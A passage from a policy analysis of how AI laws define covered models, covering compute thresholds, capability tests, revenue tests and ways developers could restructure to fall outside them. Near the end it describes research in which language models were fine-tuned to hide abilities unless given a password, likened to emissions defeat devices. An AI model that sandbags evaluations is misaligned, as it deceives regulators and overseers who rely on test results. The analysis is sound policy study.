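A lower threshold covers more models, including some well behind the leaders. It also goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 makes up for only 2.1 years of progress. Legislators would then have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^23 within three more years to keep covering the same capability. That is close to the 10^23 at which the EU starts to treat models as general-purpose, a level that hundreds of models had already passed by May 2025.

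California's annual review could find reasons to raise the compute threshold as well as to lower it. As with the EU's threshold, cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise it, and Heim and Koessler add that regulators should raise it if models above the threshold turn out to pose little risk.

A regulator could instead use "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. If A's training methods were three times as efficient as those of a reference year, A's 4.8 × 10^25 operations would count as about 1.4 × 10^26. The multiplier is hard to determine, however. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure, and developers have good reason to keep their best methods secret.

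### Testing capabilities

McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's framework says a capability threshold may make sense later, as training dangerous models takes less compute. The EU already has a limited version of this, because the Commission can designate a capable model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

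A capability test would cover Model A, and could cover Model B if distillation had given B a dangerous skill. It would cover Model C, the protein designer, only if the test included biology. But results come late, and every developer might have to pay for tests to find out whether the rule applies to it. Heim and Koessler also point out that benchmarks go out of date quickly, and that a developer might be able to lower a model's score without making it much less capable.

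Pretraining loss would be available sooner than most test results. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

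Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it would not underrate a model like A the way a compute threshold does. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability at release.

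### Regulating the company

A third option is to attach duties to the developer, regardless of how much compute each of its models used. This fits how leading companies now work. According to Transformer, they spend heavily on experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a large run. A threshold for a single model does not count most of that spending, even though the experiments help explain why the final run can be small.

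Anthropic's framework partly addresses this problem. It covers developers that make models needing more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers must publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models they offer to others, and on any substantially riskier ones they use internally. If A's developer had also made B, the report would have to cover B, even though B's compute is below any plausible threshold.

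California's size test counts a company's whole revenue, while Anthropic would count only revenue from AI. AI revenue is hard to separate out when a company adds a model to a search engine or an office subscription. Counting all revenue avoids this problem but can include a large company whose AI is harmless.

Small developers are the more serious gap. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a 2026 draft bill in Congress that would treat a company that had trained a frontier model as a "frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million in the previous year. A start-up with rich investors and no sales could train the most capable model in the country and have none of a frontier developer's duties. Anthropic's spending test would cover some such start-ups, but its threshold is $1 billion, which would pay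 for about fourteen training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the 2024 price, so a company could train several models of that size and stay below it.

This gap will widen if training keeps getting cheaper. When the cost of training a model with a given capability falls from $70 million to $3.5 million, smaller companies can afford to develop one.

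## How developers can restructure to fall outside a definition

Cheaper training will take some models out of the rules, but a developer can also avoid the rules deliberately by changing how it trains a model, what it sells, which company does the work or where it releases the result. Thresholds make this tempting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a threshold is a sharp cutoff, while most risks vary continuously. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is about as dangerous as one trained with 0.99 × 10^26, but only the first can be a frontier model under California law.

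In *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian use "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and benefits the company. They found little of it under the AI Act, which was still new, so they took examples from other industries. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, for instance, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make unregulated crops with similar qualities.

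A leading developer may save little in direct costs by restructuring. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, which is about 1% of the cost of training Model A at $1 per 10^18 operations. A developer might care more about avoiding publicity, delay or an order to withdraw its model.

### Avoidance or ordinary engineering?

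Most of the changes described below also make commercial sense. Model B, the small student model, has 8 billion parameters, while Model A uses 200 billion on every token, so B needs about a twenty-fifth of the arithmetic to write the same answer. A's developer would therefore want a model like B even if no law mentioned compute.

A company paying more for a worse product, or many companies stopping just short of a threshold, would be better evidence of avoidance. France, for example, has unusually many firms with 49 employees because extra labour duties start at 50. A cluster of models trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations would also suggest avoidance, but outsiders can't detect one because developers rarely publish their figures and outside estimates are too rough.

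Anthropic volunteered that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This doesn't look like avoidance, because the company has also proposed a lower threshold that would cover more of its models.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The clearest precedent comes from the American export controls on chips that began in 2022. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes them as an attempt to keep the chips needed for huge training runs away from rivals, particularly China. The first version restricted chips that reached both a limit on processing speed and a limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips.

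Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within about a month, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's test. It later made a similar version of its next chip and called it the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

The government responded a year later, in October 2023, by replacing the data-exchange limit with limits based on processing power, which covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, making it better suited to running models than training them. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. The government agreed to license sales again that summer.

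The 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could easily avoid it by lowering just the less important one. South Korea's test for high-performance AI has the same weakness. No AI developer is known to have said, as Nvidia did of its chip, that it designed a model to stay below a threshold.

### Changing how the model is trained

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos, examines four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. The paper focuses on the 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, but the techniques work against any similar threshold.

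| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | None, it moves compute to a later stage | Count fine-tuning above 15% of the original training |
| Distillation and other reuse | Up to about tenfold | Cover students of any teacher above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for reused models |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold for expanded models to between a half and a fifth |
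| More compute per request | About a hundredfold | Convert the extra compute into training compute and add it |

The executive order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have stopped below 10^26 operations, then continued training and called it fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos chose 15% as the minimum for counting later training because, under the scaling law they use, 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable. The EU's systemic-risk test and California's law now count a developer's later training with no such minimum, which largely closes this route for a developer working alone.

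**Reuse of earlier models.** Besides distillation, the paper describes "kickstarting", in which a student model learns from a teacher model but can surpass it, and "reincarnation", which reuses trained agents to speed up reinforcement learning. These methods would get around every compute threshold covered so far, since neither the EU nor California counts the compute used to train the teacher. But the developer needs access to a good teacher, and the student may be worse at tasks its training data didn't cover.

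The tenfold figure is rough. In one set of experiments the paper cites, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold saving, while another distilled model needed one-fiftieth of its teacher's compute. A tenfold reduction in the threshold would therefore cover some students too readily and miss others, including Model B. Even counting the data that A generated, B's total is 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, below a reduced EU threshold of 10^24. The other remedy, covering every student of a teacher above the threshold, would include B in Europe but not in California, where A itself is below the threshold.

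Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher model, which a developer trains with compute above the threshold, never releases, and uses only to make a smaller model for sale. They say the plan's success depends on whether regulators verify compute reports and look for unreleased models. The worked case below tests this plan.

In **model expansion**, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training, instead of training the larger model from scratch. Splitting the work into two stages doesn't reduce the compute that counts, because the EU includes the compute behind any reused weights and California includes the original training run. But the developer still benefits from needing less compute in total. If expansion halves the compute needed, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 operations takes 8 × 10^25 and falls outside California's law.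 The developer has to start with a suitable smaller model and accept some technical risk.

A developer can stay below a training-compute threshold by training a smaller model and letting it work longer on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about 99% of the training compute. For mathematics and coding, the reduction can be even larger, but it also takes more compute per request. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference (running a trained model). Caputo thinks the AI Act's reference to "cumulative" training compute could cover inference only if read quite broadly.

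Expense limits how far developers can use this method to avoid the law. If an ordinary answer costs one cent to generate, an answer that uses 1,000 times the compute costs $10. A business might pay that for a difficult proof but not for an email summary. The proposed remedy is hard to apply because customers often choose how long a model works, so the same weights could move from below the threshold to above it when a customer changes a setting.

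Yew and colleagues add that a developer can make its compute very hard to measure by spreading training across many devices, some of them inaccessible. It can then plausibly say it didn't know it had crossed the threshold. The law still counts all of that compute, however, and coordinating distant machines slows training, which is a large drawback for a method that gives the developer only an excuse.

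Distillation and longer reasoning are now common, and developers have obvious commercial reasons to use both. There is no public evidence that any developer chose either technique to escape a rule.

### Changing the product

The easiest thing for a developer to change is its contracts. Suppose A's developer sells A "for software development only". In the EU, A is still a general-purpose model, because the definition depends on what the model can do. The restriction is more likely to work in California, where SB 53 covers only models "designed for generality of output". A developer could argue that it designed its model for one profession, but a court would have good reason to disbelieve this if the developer trained the model on most of the internet. The developer would also have to stop advertising the model as an assistant for everything, which many customers want.

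Narrow terms work better against rules based on intended use. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidance from May, a system presented as broadly applicable counts as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider excludes them. The provider of a general chatbot built on A could therefore exclude decisions about benefits and leave the stricter duties to any customer that changed the system's purpose. Yew and colleagues predicted the reverse tactic of marketing an education product as general-purpose because the duties for models are lighter. Under the draft guidance, that product would count as intended for high-risk uses unless the company excluded them.

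Genuine human review usually takes a system out of South Korea's high-impact class, so a benefits office could also try to avoid that class by paying one employee to approve everything System D recommends. To show that the review wasn't genuine, an inspector would need to see how often the employee disagreed with the system.

A developer could take a model outside the EU's indicative criterion by removing a type of output. Filtering out its text wouldn't be enough, because the model could still generate it. The developer would have to retrain the model to produce, say, only mouse movements, and would lose most of its customers. Even then, the European Commission could treat the model as general-purpose under the exception for models that don't meet the criterion. No developer is known to have tried this.

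Companies often bundle AI with existing products. In January 2025, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to consumer subscriptions for its office software and raised the price. This is an ordinary way to sell a new feature, and any other motive would be hard to prove. For a supplier to the US government, bundling can also bring AI within the exception for common commercial products, although newer purchasing rules without that exception have reduced the benefit. Bundling doesn't help a model's developer in the EU, because the developer's duties continue when the model becomes part of a system.

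Finally, a developer could divide one product among several models. Five specialists trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would all be below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, though training all five would take 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost as much as A. A program could send each question to the right specialist, and the user would see a single chatbot.

Under the Commission's rule, later development belongs to the same model, so the developer can't cut costs by starting all five models from one large pre-training run. Five separate runs might work, but each model would have to learn grammar and general knowledge again. The developer would pay nearly as much as it did for A and get five models, each with less than a fifth of A's training. Many products already combine several models, usually to save money by sending easy questions to a small model.

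### Changing the company

A developer could avoid a rule based on revenue by putting its AI work in a subsidiary that earns nothing. SB 53 prevents this by counting the developer's revenue together with that of every company under the same control, even if that control runs through a chain of holding companies.

However, it doesn't define "control". A large company could own 49% of an AI laboratory, supply all its chips and have the exclusive right to sell its models. Whether that amounts to control would depend on the contracts. Avoiding control would carry a real risk for the company, because the laboratory could then refuse its requests or go to a rival.

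The affiliate rule also combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. On a literal reading, two subsidiaries of one parent could therefore split the training of a frontier model without either becoming a frontier developer, just as two unrelated companies could. A court might decide that the parent used all the compute because it controls both subsidiaries. Until a court does, setting up a second company is an easy way to gain a plausible argument for falling outside the definition. No developer is publicly known to have done this.

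The EU's rules for models don't depend on revenue, so splitting the company has less effect under them. A company that has a model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market is the provider, whoever ran the training. If a developer pays a contractor to fine-tune its model, that work also counts as the developer's own, and the one-third rule for independent modifiers doesn't apply. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but might be the consortium itself.

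### Keeping a model out of a market

A developer can also keep its best model in-house. The EU's exemption for purely internal use is narrow, and in California the developer avoids only the public report required at the model's release. Developers keep some models internal, as OpenAI did with the research model involved in the Hugging Face incident, but testing a model before release is normal and doesn't show that a developer intends to avoid the law.

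Staying out of the EU altogether is the best-documented method. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment and complained specifically about data protection law and the use of Europeans' data for training. A month earlier, Apple had delayed its Apple Intelligence features there because of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms. Apple said the Act's requirements for compatibility with other companies' products could weaken users' privacy and security. It released the features in the EU in April 2025.

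Both cases show that a large developer will give up European customers, at least for a while, when it dislikes a rule, although neither company gave the AI Act's definitions as its reason.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there, but let Europeans use products that contained them. That wording would probably not prevent Meta from counting as the provider under the Commission's later guidelines. If another company sells a product containing the model in the EU, the model's developer is the provider unless it has clearly excluded use of the model there, "including its integration into AI systems" meant for that market. A developer that wants to avoid a provider's duties therefore has to give up EU sales through its customers as well as its own.

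Publishing the weights is a milder option that removes some of the EU's documentation duties for models without systemic risk. Yew and colleagues warned of "open-washing", in which a company calls a model open while restricting it. The European Commission's guidelines address much of this, because a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

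### A worked case: selling only the student

Suppose a developer sets up an affiliate with no revenue. The affiliate trains Model A, uses it to write training data for Model B, and gives the developer only that text. The developer then trains Model B on the text, sells Model B, and withdraws Model A from sale.

The change has no effect in California because A, which was trained with 4.8 × 10^25 operations, was never a frontier model there. If A had 500 billion active parameters instead of 200 billion, the developer would have a reason to make the change, because training would take 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

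The affiliate would now be a frontier developer. It has no revenue of its own, but the law also counts the original company's revenue of $500 million or more, so the affiliate would be a *large* frontier developer. It would avoid only the public report on A's release, because nobody outside the group would have access to A. The original company would not have to report on B, because B is far too small to require it.

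Setting up a second company could bring back the duty to publish. If the original company sent its own requests to A, the affiliate might be making A available to a "third party", a term that SB 53 doesn't define, and that would count as deployment. A single company using its own model wouldn't be making it available to a third party.

The new structure might help the group avoid paying penalties. SB 53 uses the original company's revenue to decide that the affiliate is large, but the duties and fines fall on the affiliate, which may have no money. The vetoed SB 1047 would have directed courts to look past company boundaries if a group had arranged them to avoid liability and they would make it harder to recover money. SB 53 has no such clause.

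In the EU, the developer does have something to gain, because the original 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP is enough to put A in the systemic-risk tier. Its lawyers would argue that A is no longer on the market. The Commission could answer that the internal use of A is essential to B, just as it could if a single company kept A in-house. The affiliate doesn't weaken this answer. If the original company is a third party, the affiliate is using A to provide it with a service. If not, the group is using A internally to make a product for everyone else.

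The lawyers' best reply is that A finished its work before B went on sale, and B now runs without A. The Commission's guidelines don't settle whether a process that has ended is still "essential for providing" the product.

B's position is better for the developer because B stays below both EU compute thresholds. The Commission could still find that B is general-purpose, or that it is a later version of A developed on the same provider's behalf.

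| | If the group sells A | If it sells only B |
|---|---|---|
| California, A at 4.8 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties |
| California, A at 1.2 × 10^26 | All the duties of a large frontier developer | The same, except the report on A's release |
| EU, A at 4.8 × 10^25 | A is in the systemic-risk tier | A is arguably still in the tier, B is probably outside it |

Making B costs about $670,000 at $1 per 10^18 operations, but withdrawing A costs far more. If A earned $400 million a year and B could earn $100 million, the group would give up $300 million a year. The maximum EU fine for a company with revenue of $500 million is €15 million, so keeping A on the market illegally would be cheaper until the Commission ordered its withdrawal. The plan makes financial sense only if B can do most of what A's customers pay for.

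### What the countermeasures cost

Each countermeasure makes a rule harder to avoid, but may also make it harder for honest developers to know whether the rule applies to them.

| Countermeasure | What it stops | What it misses | Cost in legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative compute | Moving training into later stages | Distillation, more compute per request | Low |
| Counting the teacher's compute | Distillation | Teachers that nobody discloses | High, unless limited to the developer's own teachers |
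| Affiliate rules | Hiding revenue in another company | Companies linked only by contract | Low to moderate |
| Designation | Any method the authority notices | Models it doesn't notice | High before a decision, low afterwards |
| General anti-avoidance clause | Arrangements without a real business purpose | Changes with a good commercial reason | Very high |

Counting training compute cumulatively is the easiest approach to justify. A developer has records of its own training, though it may have to guess how much compute went into weights it got from someone else.

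Counting a teacher's compute would put every student of A above the systemic-risk threshold, even a small chatbot for phones. An unrelated developer might not know A's training compute, or even that some of the text it collected from the internet came from A. A narrower rule could count a teacher's compute only when the teacher and student belong to the same corporate group. The developer would then have all the compute figures, and the rule would stop the incognito teacher without affecting other developers who use synthetic data.

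An affiliate rule could close the gap in SB 53 by adding up affiliates' compute as well as their revenue. Companies already know who their affiliates are, so the rule would create little new uncertainty, except where it is unclear whether one company controls another.

Designation doesn't depend on how the developer avoided the threshold, but it is limited mainly by staffing. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. They can study a few suspicious models closely but can't test every small one. Clearer criteria would help developers predict designation decisions. However, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to postpone and made a review of the compute threshold a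 priority.

Designation also depends on accurate test results. Yew and colleagues describe research in which GPT-4 and Claude models were fine-tuned to hide particular abilities unless the user gave a password. They compare this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced a car's emissions only during tests. A developer that did this deliberately would be deceiving the regulator, which goes well beyond avoiding a definition. The regulator would detect the deception more easily with access to the model's weights and training records.

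A general anti-avoidance clause lets an authority disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape a rule. EU tax law has one for arrangements that lack valid commercial reasons, and the Digital Markets Act forbids platforms from splitting up their services to stay below its thresholds. The AI Act has no equivalent for model developers. EU courts recognise a general principle against abusing EU law, but nobody has yet tested it on a compute threshold.

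Such a clause would work well against the affiliate in the worked case, especially if the affiliate had no staff and no function except to own A. It would be much less useful against distillation, because the developer can prove that B is cheaper to run. A judge would have to decide which of two real motives mattered more, cutting running costs or avoiding the definition, and the developer couldn't know the judge's decision when it planned the training run.
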